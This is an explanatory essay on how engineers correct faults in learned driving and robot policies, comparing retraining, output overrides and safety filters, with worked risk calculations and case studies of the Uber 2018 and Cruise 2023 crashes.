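A policy can learn to brake for the wrong reason and still match its training data almost perfectly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of a network trained on the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians. Both imitate the driver well on the recordings, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

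In the recordings, the brake light is an excellent predictor of braking, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. Imitation learning rewards only a close match to the driver's actions, so it can't distinguish a cause of braking from something that merely accompanies it, a problem called causal confusion. Once the network is driving, its own actions determine whether the light comes on, and the correlation in the recordings no longer holds.

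de Haan and colleagues point to another team's experiment in the video game GTA V, in which one of two otherwise identical policies also received the car's recent path. That policy predicted unseen recordings better, with an error measure of 0.83 against 0.99. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, so that difference is the least certain of the three.

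The overpass car could have learned its habit in this way if drivers in the recordings often slowed under bridges because traffic was queueing there. Retraining on more of the same recordings would only reinforce the link between shadows and braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-learning setup in which such a shortcut exactly solves the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it. The engineers would need recordings in which shadows and braking do not occur together, such as ones where drivers passed through a shadow at full speed because there was no traffic in it.

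de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network to work with any selection of its inputs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. Multiplying them item by item ($\odot$) hides every input marked 0. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ selections, and the recordings aren't enough to identify the right one. The researchers therefore let policies with different selections act and compared their rewards, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most.

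The result resembles feature suppression, since the final step only switches inputs off, but here the network has been trained to work without them. The method also needs each input to represent a separate thing, such as "shadow" or "lorry", and camera pixels don't represent things this way.

Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still lists several forms of the problem, including driving policies that take the car's speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another, so retraining can also become piecemeal correction. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert for the right action while the policy drives, which is expensive.

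Even so, causal confusion is a good argument for retraining, because a false cause can lead to both unnecessary braking and late braking. *CausalVAD* (2026) gives the example of a planner that associates braking with junctions, which might slow down at an empty junction and also react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere. Likewise, a car that has learned to rely on shadows may brake too late for a lorry in full sun. An override that cancels the response to shadows would not fix this late braking, which is the more dangerous fault.

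*CausalVAD* retrains the planner with an added module meant to weaken such links. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) changes the training signal instead. Human drivers' paths contain movements that nothing in the scene explains, so the planner is also trained on lane centrelines and the predicted movements of nearby vehicles.

Some false causes can be removed without retraining, however. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, worked with frozen planners that keep an internal list of detected objects. They removed one object at a time and measured how far the planned path moved:

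$$r_i = \big\lVert f(Q, e) - f_{\setminus i}(Q, e) \big\rVert$$

where $Q$ is the list of objects, $e$ is the car's own state and $f_{\setminus i}$ is the planner without object $i$. A separate calculation from positions and speeds then estimated whether the object could physically matter to the car. If it strongly influenced the plan but could not matter, the method hid it from the planner.

In an artificial benchmark with known irrelevant objects, the method identified false causes with an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.50 for the next best method. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Methods based only on influence hid real hazards as well as irrelevant objects. On real recordings, the planner SparseDrive responded on average 9.5 times as strongly to relevant objects as to irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a real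 hazard did. Hiding the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 0.1 metres, so an engineer could not have used those scores to tell whether the edit had helped.

Geometry can thus distinguish a roadside object from the car ahead, but it would probably not help the overpass car. If that car detects the shadow as an obstacle in its lane, the calculation will rate the shadow as relevant and protect it.

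### The car that stopped for a cyclist

Engineers have to find the cause of a behaviour before they can correct it, and the obvious explanation may be wrong. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) studied a planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving to score candidate paths. They replaced its final scoring layer with CW-Net and kept the rest of the network frozen. One new layer converts the planner's internal vector into probabilities for labelled situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and another calculates each path's score from those probabilities alone. The labels are therefore part of the decision, unlike a written explanation that a model produces alongside its path. In closed-loop simulation, driving scores changed by less than 1%.

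The team then tested the system on a Motional robotaxi on a closed course. The car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Rule-based backup systems had overridden the planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which reported the study's publication in *Nature*, describes the backup as emergency braking triggered when the car got too close.

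An engineer who believed the planner was stopping for the cyclist might have found the stops too abrupt and relaxed the emergency brake, removing the cyclist's only protection.

In a case similar to the overpass, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. CW-Net indicated "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. An override making the planner ignore cones would not have fixed the false braking and might have caused the car to hit cones elsewhere.

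Retraining can also fail if the cause of an error is misread. More recordings of cyclists would have achieved little while the planner had no input that represented them. A hand-written output check, which Kendall's approach is meant to do without, kept the car from hitting the cyclist. CW-Net's labels also need checking, because their average precision on held-out data was 23%, meaning that fewer than one in four positive labels was correct. Kenny and colleagues could trust their explanations in these two cases because they removed the cone and examined the planner's chosen paths.

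### Replacing the perception module under a frozen policy

If the parts of a driving system depend closely on each other, changing one should disrupt the others. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, tested this on a system with a perception module, which compresses camera and lidar data into a vector, and a policy that drives from that vector. They froze the policy and swapped in a perception module trained on the same data for the same task from a different random starting point. On its own, the new module labelled the road layout almost as accurately as the old one (0.586 against 0.593), but the driving score fell from 98.6 out of 100 to 34.9.

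The new module had learned much the same information but encoded it differently. A value that used to mean "vehicle on the left" might now mean something else, and the policy had not been trained on the new encoding. If the overpass car's engineers retrained only the part that processes images, to make it better at recognising shadows, they could disrupt responses that have nothing to do with bridges. The disruption would probably be smaller than in this experiment, because they would start from the existing weights rather than random ones.

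The researchers then compared full retraining of the policy with a much smaller repair. They inserted one layer that translates the new vectors into the old encoding, and left both modules frozen. The driving scores were these:

| Change to the perception module | No repair | Policy retrained | Translation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting point | 34.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Different sensors | 15.3 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
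| Trained on real images, used in a simulator | 34.8 | 35.1 | 89.9 |

When the sensors changed, retraining gave a better result than the translation layer, but it took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps of simulated driving, while the translation layer took 0.91 hours to train. Retraining failed when the perception module had been trained on real images, probably because that module worked poorly in the simulator and only the translation layer had learned from labelled simulator images.

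The large drops support the claim that the parts are tightly coupled, but the repairs weaken the conclusion that engineers must retrain everything. A local correction works well when the information is present and only its encoding has changed, but the overpass car may lack the information. The driving tests also covered only one manoeuvre, a right turn into dense traffic, so a translated policy could have lost rarer responses without anyone noticing.

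### Retraining on dangerous scenes

Retraining also has side effects. In Guan and Li's comparison, the fine-tuned policy kept only 59.5% of the originally safe scenarios safe, but it had trained only on failures. Adding ordinary driving to the training data is the obvious remedy, and Rempe, Philion and colleagues tried something similar with a simpler planner in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021).

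The system STRIVE starts from recorded traffic and alters the other vehicles' movements until the tested planner crashes. A learned traffic model keeps the movements plausible, and a further step discards scenes in which it can find no safe path. The tested planner was rule-based, with a few adjustable settings such as maximum speed and acceleration. The researchers searched for the settings that caused the fewest collisions and did not retrain a network.

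| Tuning | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Collisions, dangerous scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| Ordinary and dangerous scenes together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for danger, chosen by a learned classifier | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning on both kinds of scene prevented many of the collisions in dangerous scenes but made ordinary driving worse. At these rates, it would reduce total collisions only if dangerous scenes made up more than about 7.5% of driving, and they are much rarer than that on real roads. The average impact speed of the remaining collisions in dangerous scenes also rose from 10.5 to 13.9 m/s. An impact at the higher speed carries about 75% more energy, so harm may not have fallen even though there were fewer of these collisions.

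Rempe and colleagues attributed the problem to using one group of settings for all driving. They added a second group for dangerous situations and trained a classifier to choose between the two based on the previous two seconds of traffic. This returned the collision rate in ordinary driving to 4.6% and kept about five sixths of the improvement in dangerous scenes. The classifier works much like the gate of an output override, so in this experiment a targeted change did better than a general one.

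Retraining may not do better in a large network. Elluswamy's argument for a single model depends on the model having enough capacity to improve on many kinds of situation at once, which a planner with a handful of settings clearly lacks. STRIVE does show that adding dangerous scenes to the training mix can raise accident risk even when the score on those scenes improves.

### Removing Highway Code rules one at a time

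Engineers can also retrain the whole policy but aim the reward at particular behaviours. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, did this with parts of the UK Highway Code. They first trained a small vision-language-action model to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Apart from a small bonus, the reward for an action $a$ was

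$$R(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r(a) \;-\; \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that apply to the scene, $s_r(a)$ is +1 if the action satisfies rule $r$ and −1 if it violates it, and $a^*$ is the action of the driver being imitated. The three rules covered yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, suiting speed to the conditions, and keeping a safe following distance.

After training by imitation alone, the model never slowed when it had to yield, and it kept to a safe speed in only 43.6% of icy-road cases. The researchers explain that the demonstrations did not always follow the rules either, so more imitation would have preserved the fault. When the rules were added to the reward, the best version satisfied both requirements in every test case. This strongly supports changing the training signal when a behaviour comes from the training data. In the other two versions,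 yielding improved at first, but violations then stayed between 10% and 35% with frequent spikes, so further training could partly undo a correction.

The team then retrained the best version with one rule at a time left out of the reward. The violation rates, averaged over three runs, were these:

| Rules in the reward | Yielding | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
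| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Removing the yielding rule raised yielding violations from 0.0% to 6.1%. Removing the speed rule raised them almost as much, to 5.4%, even though the model was still being rewarded for yielding, and removing the following-distance rule raised them to 4.4%. These results contradict Dagda and colleagues' conclusion that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes, although removing the yielding rule did leave violations of the other two rules nearly unchanged.

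One likely reason is that all three rules reward slowing down, so each strengthens a general tendency to brake. The best version braked in 38.7% of its straight-road decisions, compared with about 30% for the other two. The reward has no term for progress, and only the penalty for departing from the demonstrations discourages needless braking. This kind of training could make a car's false braking worse while its rule scores improve.

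The percentages may also understate the failures. With all three rules, the model's average score for following distance implies violations in about 10% of the scenes where that rule applied, but the table gives 5.9%. The table's rates therefore probably include scenes where a rule did not apply. If so, the 6.1% could mean that the car failed to yield in most of the scenes where it should have. The same rule-checking software supplied the reward and graded the results, so the tests would not reveal errors in that software. They would also miss errors that arise in longer drives, because they all used recorded frames.

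A targeted training signal can correct a behaviour learned incorrectly through imitation, but it can also change other behaviours. Suppose engineers removed the speed rule because the car was too slow in the rain, and the car then began failing to yield to pedestrians. Their speed test results would hardly change (0.1% to 0.2%), so they would discover the problem only if they also repeated the yielding test.

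## Whether unchanged behaviour elsewhere means unchanged risk elsewhere

Retraining for one behaviour can disturb another, as when Dagda and colleagues' speed rule disturbed yielding. A gated output override avoids this, because while the gate is closed the policy takes the same action as before in any given situation. Risk outside the edit's scope can still change, because the override can change which situations the car gets into.

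Accident risk depends on how often the car meets each situation, $w(s)$, and on the chance of a crash from there, $P_f(k \mid s)$. An override that leaves behaviour elsewhere unchanged can still change both. If the overpass car holds its speed under one bridge, it reaches the next junction a few seconds earlier, with different vehicles around it. Most such changes are harmless and should roughly cancel out over many trips. A result from reinforcement learning shows where to look for exceptions.

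### From one changed action to the risk of a whole trip

The result is called the performance difference lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes it as expressing the difference between two policies through differences in their individual actions. Researchers mostly use it for rewards, but *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) gives a version for any loss function, so it can also be applied to crashes.

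Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the override. The state $s_t$ contains everything relevant at time step $t$, including the positions and speeds of other road users. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that the trip ends in a crash if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the original policy drives the rest of the way. For a trip of $T$ steps,

$$P_{\pi'}(\text{crash}) - P_{\pi}(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big( Q_\pi\big(s_t, \pi'(s_t)\big) - Q_\pi\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big) \Big)\right]$$

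The first term in the sum is the chance of a later crash if the edited policy chooses the current action and the original policy then takes over. The second is the same chance if the original policy also chooses the current action. Their difference is how much this one action raises or lowers the chance of a crash. The sum adds these differences over the trip, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}$ averages the total over the trips the edited car would make.

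To prove this, suppose the edited policy drives the first $t$ steps and the original policy drives the rest. If $t$ is zero, the original policy drives the whole trip, and if $t$ equals $T$, the edited policy does. Increasing $t$ by one changes only which policy chooses the action at one step, and the original policy still drives afterwards. The crash probability therefore changes by the average of the difference in the brackets. Adding up all $T$ changes gives the full difference in crash probability between the two policies.

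When the gate is closed, both policies choose the same action, so the difference is zero. All the added risk therefore originates in the moments when the override acts, which are the only ones left in the sum. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) uses a similar lemma for a recommendation system in which only one component changes. In the scenarios that Guan and Li's original policy had passed, the gated correction was active 1.19% of the time, and the 13 new failures presumably began during those periods.

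However, $Q_\pi$ covers the rest of the trip, so the crash may come later, in a situation the edit did not target. Suppose the overpass car is travelling at 30 m/s and its policy starts to brake 100 metres from a broken-down lorry. With the same brakes as in the earlier example, it needs 90 metres to stop, so it stops just in time. Suppose instead that the override treats the lorry as a shadow and holds the speed for one second before the gate closes. The original policy then brakes as hard as it can, but the lorry is only 70 metres away. The car hits it at about 15 m/s, roughly three seconds after the override ended. An engineer who looked only at those three seconds would find the unedited network braking correctly.

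The lemma averages over the edited car's trips, which engineers cannot record before they put the edit on the road. They can swap the two policies in the formula and average over the original car's trips, but $Q$ is then calculated with the edited policy driving the rest of the trip. Old recordings can therefore show where the override would first act, but engineers need a closed-loop test to find out what would happen next.

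The lemma also applies to feature suppression and weight edits. But these may change the output slightly in nearly every scene, so engineers may not have a short list of moments to examine.

An override can add risk by acting when it should not, by leaving the car in a situation the original policy handles badly, or by causing other drivers to react or other rules to activate.

### When the override acts at the wrong moment

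Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule suppresses the overpass car's braking 201 times per million miles. In 200 of those cases there is no hazard, and each suppression avoids a 1-in-2,000 chance that someone hits the car from behind. In the remaining case the hazard is real, and suppression adds a 30% chance of a crash.

| | No hazard | Real hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressions per million miles | 200 | 1 |
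| Change in the chance of a crash, each time | −0.05% | +30% |
| Change in crashes per million miles | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The rule is right 99.5% of the time and still causes three crashes for each one it prevents. To find the break-even point, let $p$ be the share of suppressions in which the hazard is real, $b$ the chance of a crash that a correct suppression avoids, and $h$ the chance that a wrong one adds. The rule lowers the number of crashes only if

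$$p\,h < (1-p)\,b, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{b}{h} = \frac{0.0005}{0.3} = \frac{1}{600}$$

So the rule does as much harm as good when about one in 600 suppressions involves a real hazard. In the example, the rate is about three times that.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If hitting a real obstacle is five times as severe as being hit from behind, the limit for accident risk becomes about one in 3,000. With the figures used earlier to compare false braking with missed obstacles (one crash in 10,000 and one in two), the limit would be about one in 5,000. Engineers would have to estimate both $b$ and $h$ for their own cars, which is especially hard for $h$ because wrong suppressions should be rare.

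The share of real hazards also depends on the underlying policy. Suppose the car meets 20 real hazards under bridges per million miles and the override's check misses one of them, which is the single wrong suppression in the example. To break even, the check could miss no more than one in 60. If engineers then improve the network so that it brakes for 20 shadows per million miles instead of 200, the override prevents only 0.01 crashes but still causes 0.3, and its check could miss no more than one real hazard in 600. An unchanged override that once reduced risk can therefore start to increase it because the policy has improved. Engineers would need to reconsider every old override each time they release a new network.

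It may be better to limit how hard the car brakes under a bridge than to cancel the braking. The engineers could lift the limit as soon as the radar detects something. If this milder rule halved the benefit of each correct suppression but cut the added risk of a wrong one from 30% to 3%, it would prevent 0.05 crashes per million miles and cause 0.03. These figures are also invented, but they show why what an override makes the car do matters as much as the override's accuracy. In both the Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023, a hand-written rule acted at the wrong moment.

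### When the original policy takes over again

A correct override can still leave the car in a worse situation afterwards. A policy trained by imitation has mostly seen the situations that human drivers get into, and *LaWanle* (2026) notes that its errors compound once it leaves them. The same paper reports a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a rule-based planner. Learned policies seem to be weakest in the events most likely to trigger an override, and they have to take over again when the override ends.

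The clearest experiments on this problem use robot arms. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, trained two vision-language-action models to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer. They then placed an obstacle on the direct path. A safety filter represented the robot's hand and the obstacle as ellipsoids and changed each movement just enough to keep them apart. They tried each combination 20 times, and these are the shares of runs in which the robot completed its task, whether or not it hit the obstacle:

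| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The robot hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. But in three of the four comparisons, the filter made the robot less likely to finish. Huang and colleagues explain that the filter pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations barely covered, and the model had not learned to continue from there. They then replaced most of the repetitive demonstrations with the same number of varied ones, such as curved paths and paths offset to the left or right, all without an obstacle. With the same filter, success rose to at least 65%, which supports their explanation.

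Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, compared two safety filters for robots. The steering filter moved the robot away from a moving object, while the slowing filter kept it on its planned path and only slowed or stopped it. In three simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 70% of runs with the slowing filter installed but its safety stops switched off, and in 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule, with the stops on. With the steering filter, it succeeded in 4%. When a real robot sorted blocks next to a person, it succeeded 43% of the time with the steering filter and 80% with the slowing filter.

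This result depends on a design choice that most driving policies do not share, so it does not show that braking is always the safer kind of override. Römer and colleagues deliberately gave the real robot's policy no information about speed, so the policy received much the same input when the arm was slowed as when it moved normally. Driving policies commonly receive the car's speed or recent motion, so an unexpected stop is a new situation for them. Braking a car can also cause a rear-end collision, a risk that a robot arm does not face.

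In these two studies, failure mostly meant an unfinished task rather than an accident. An unfinished task can also be dangerous on a road, since a car that doesn't know how to continue may stop in a live lane, but the figures don't show that filters cause crashes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it counted failures separately from unfinished tasks. One filter raised the failure rate of a policy trained by imitation from 44% to 51%, but lowered that of a policy trained by reinforcement learning from 41% to 30%. A filter that also avoided unfamiliar situations cut the imitation-trained policy's failure rate to 15%, but the share of unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 28%. So engineers cannot assume that a filter tested with one policy will be safe with another.

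Results from driving studies are less worrying. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found that their guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians on Fail2Drive and left the average driving score unchanged. If the frozen policy had regularly failed to recover after interventions, that score should have dropped. The guard also narrows the zone it checks when the planned path swings out around an obstacle, so that it doesn't block the manoeuvre halfway.

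Shu and colleagues addressed the problem through training data. They had first retrained a copy of their planner's final stage only on recorded drives, so it learned only from positions that a human driver reached. They then added 11,114 simulated drives by their own system and a penalty for passing too close to other road users. Scenes with an at-fault collision or road departure fell from 58 to 45. On the hidden test, however, the complete system drove 2.28 km per at-fault incident, compared with 3.55 km for an earlier version without these additions. The hidden scenes last only five seconds each, so each figure probably rests on about ten incidents or fewer, and the difference may be due to chance.

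Another remedy is to train the policy with the override already in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robot's policy is trained with the same safety filter that it will have in use, and learns from the filter's interventions to choose actions that do not trigger them. This also addresses the warning in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) that frequent or large interventions can pull the robot far from the behaviour its designers intended.

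These remedies all change the network, so they give up the guarantee of unchanged behaviour elsewhere that made the override attractive. Engineers can keep the network frozen and accept that it may cope badly after an intervention, or they can train it to cope and test all its behaviour again. Training also doesn't remove the need for the override. When Huang and colleagues removed the filter from the two versions of π0.5 they had trained on more varied movements, the robot avoided the obstacle in 80% and 65% of runs. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures fell to 50% and 35%.

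For the overpass car, this danger depends on what is under the bridge. If the road is empty, the override keeps the car in its lane at normal speed, which is common in the recordings of human driving, so the policy should take over smoothly. If a lorry is there, the policy takes over at full speed with too little room to stop. Careful drivers almost never get into that position, so the recordings contain few examples of swerving or braking from it.

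### When other drivers and other rules respond

Other drivers respond to what the car does. The lemma accounts for these responses, because the state includes the other vehicles and $Q_\pi$ covers whatever they do next. Tests with replayed traffic leave these responses out.

The lemma does not cover slower changes in people's habits, because it compares two policies in the same environment. The textbook uses a separate result to compare one policy in two environments. Suppose drivers have learned to keep well back from a model of car known for false braking. After engineers fix the fault, those drivers may gradually follow more closely, and one of them may hit the car the next time it brakes hard for a real hazard. The override would then have added risk at a moment when its gate was closed. This example is a guess about how people would behave, but it shows that the claim that all added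 risk is traceable to moments of override assumes people's habits stay the same.

An override can also clash with other software in the car. Engineers use the term "feature interaction" for cases where one function changes how another behaves. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, give the example of an emergency brake that sends a command to stop while the cruise control sends a command to keep pace with the vehicle ahead. If the cruise control's command takes priority, the car may crash even though each function works as designed.

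The researchers studied two versions of an industrial system with four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. A set of integration rules determined which function's command reached the brakes, throttle and steering. The company's engineers had already written these rules to resolve every conflict they knew about. The researchers then searched for conflicts the engineers had missed by varying the positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of fog. They counted a failure only if the complete system broke a safety requirement that the responsible function met when it ran alone.

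The researchers repeated the 12-hour search 20 times. On average, it found 5.9 failures in one version and 7.2 in the other. They showed the engineers four of these failures, chosen at random, and the engineers confirmed that all four were real and that they had not known about them.

Two simpler ways of choosing tests found fewer failures. Tests chosen only to run every branch of the integration rules found an average of 0.4 and 1.8 failures, and tests also chosen to break the safety requirements found 2.1 and 2.8. The most successful method did both and also searched for moments when one function overrode another in a way that could be unsafe. All three methods ran every branch of the rules, so a test suite can exercise every rule and still miss nearly all the harmful combinations.

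Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, went on to repair such failures. Each of their two systems had 204 integration rules, which allow 20,706 pairs. The engineers had written nine tests for one system, which failed four, and seven for the other, which failed two. In one failure, the car was following a faster vehicle past a speed-limit sign. The rule for keeping up with traffic came before the rule for obeying signs, so the car never slowed down.

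The repair program, ARIEL, changed the rules' thresholds, comparisons or order, and checked each new version in simulation. In all 20 runs on each system, it found a version that passed every test, after an average of 5 hours for one system and 11 for the other. For the speed-limit failure, it swapped the two rules and adjusted the distance at which the sign took effect. A simpler random search using the same kinds of change fixed every failure in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

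Before showing the engineers these repairs, the researchers asked how they would fix each failure. In almost every case, the engineers proposed adding a new rule for the conditions that had caused it, which is how a targeted override usually begins. Yet they agreed that they should avoid new rules where changing existing ones would do, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain and each addition may introduce new faults. They also said they could not have worked out ARIEL's repairs by hand.

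Passing nine or seven tests is weak evidence that a repair did no harm elsewhere. The engineers had designed those tests to run every branch of the rules, and the 2018 study found that tests chosen for this purpose miss most interactions. A repaired system could pass them all and still contain new conflicts. The researchers would have had to rerun their earlier search on the repaired rules to check for them.

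Neither study involved a learned driving policy, but adding an output override to one also creates several sources of commands and a rule that chooses between them. The overpass car's engineers would have to decide whether their rule outranks the emergency brake. If it does, a mistaken override cancels the car's last protection against the lorry. If the emergency brake outranks the rule and relies on the same cameras, it may stop the car for the shadow anyway. An emergency brake that used radar alone would avoid this conflict, provided the radar could tell a stationary lorry from the bridge above it.

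## What happened when such rules were changed on public roads

Companies have already added, removed and rewritten rules like these in cars on public roads. When a company in the United States finds a safety defect in its driving software, it files a recall report with NHTSA describing the fault, how the company discovered it and the remedy, usually a software update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, also investigates some crashes in depth.

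These records overrepresent failures, because an update that goes wrong can lead to a recall, while one that corrects a driving fault and harms nobody is seldom publicly recorded. The cases therefore show how a changed rule can cause harm, but not how often it does. Most involve rules in the software around learned components, and none is a known edit inside a network, so they are better evidence about output overrides than about feature suppression or weight edits. Companies write the recall reports themselves, so "no known collisions" means none that the company knew of.

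### Uber's delay before emergency braking

In 2018 Uber was testing modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator in the driver's seat. Its engineers worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car brake or swerve violently. They added a rule called action suppression to prevent this, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

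The rule took effect when avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s², or to change its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. For one second, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no warning that it had begun. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

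On the night of 18 March, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, and one of the cars hit and killed her. These are the main steps in the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified it as an unknown, stationary object |
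| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified it as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Found an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Found a bicycle fully in the car's path and began action suppression |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended suppression, sounded the alarm and planned to slow gently |
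| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control as the operator took the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably have changed little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began, and stopping at 7 m/s² would have taken about 27 metres. Without the delay, the software would have determined a second earlier that it could not prevent the crash, and would then have sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, the impact speed would have been under 20 mph, by the same rough calculation. But the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have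 kept the impact speed above 30 mph. The delay, that limit and the rule against braking hard for an unavoidable crash all prevented a much slower impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no rule for which system's braking commands took priority if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

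The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not action suppression. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The agency also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. But it found that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable and by disabling the Volvo system. Uber's design relied on an attentive operator to deal with emergencies, and the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn.

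After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 m/s³ and kept the Volvo system on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the suppression period may not have been necessary. However, its cars were by then driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so the result is weak evidence about fast roads, where false braking is most dangerous.

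The engineers also corrected the underlying fault. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software, the car recognised the woman at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. With better recognition, the car would not have reached the emergency in which the suppression rule mattered.

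Uber's rule resembles one the overpass car's engineers might write. It failed in the way one might fear from the earlier break-even calculation, since one wrong suppression can outweigh hundreds of correct ones.

### Cruise's rule for pulling over after a collision

A car that stays in place after a collision can block traffic and may cause another crash. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, therefore had its cars pull over after many collisions, though they stayed in place after others. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

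On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car alongside. The Cruise car braked hard and moved to the right but struck the pedestrian before it stopped. Its software misclassified this as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise described this in its filing as "pulling the individual forward".

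The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the rule then made the vehicle pull over, which was dangerous. Pulling over could have been reasonable after a real side impact, but here staying put would have been safer, even with the misclassification.

The recalled software had been in use since October 2021. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to find out how often the fault might recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Most test programmes would cover far less than even 10 million miles for a single update.

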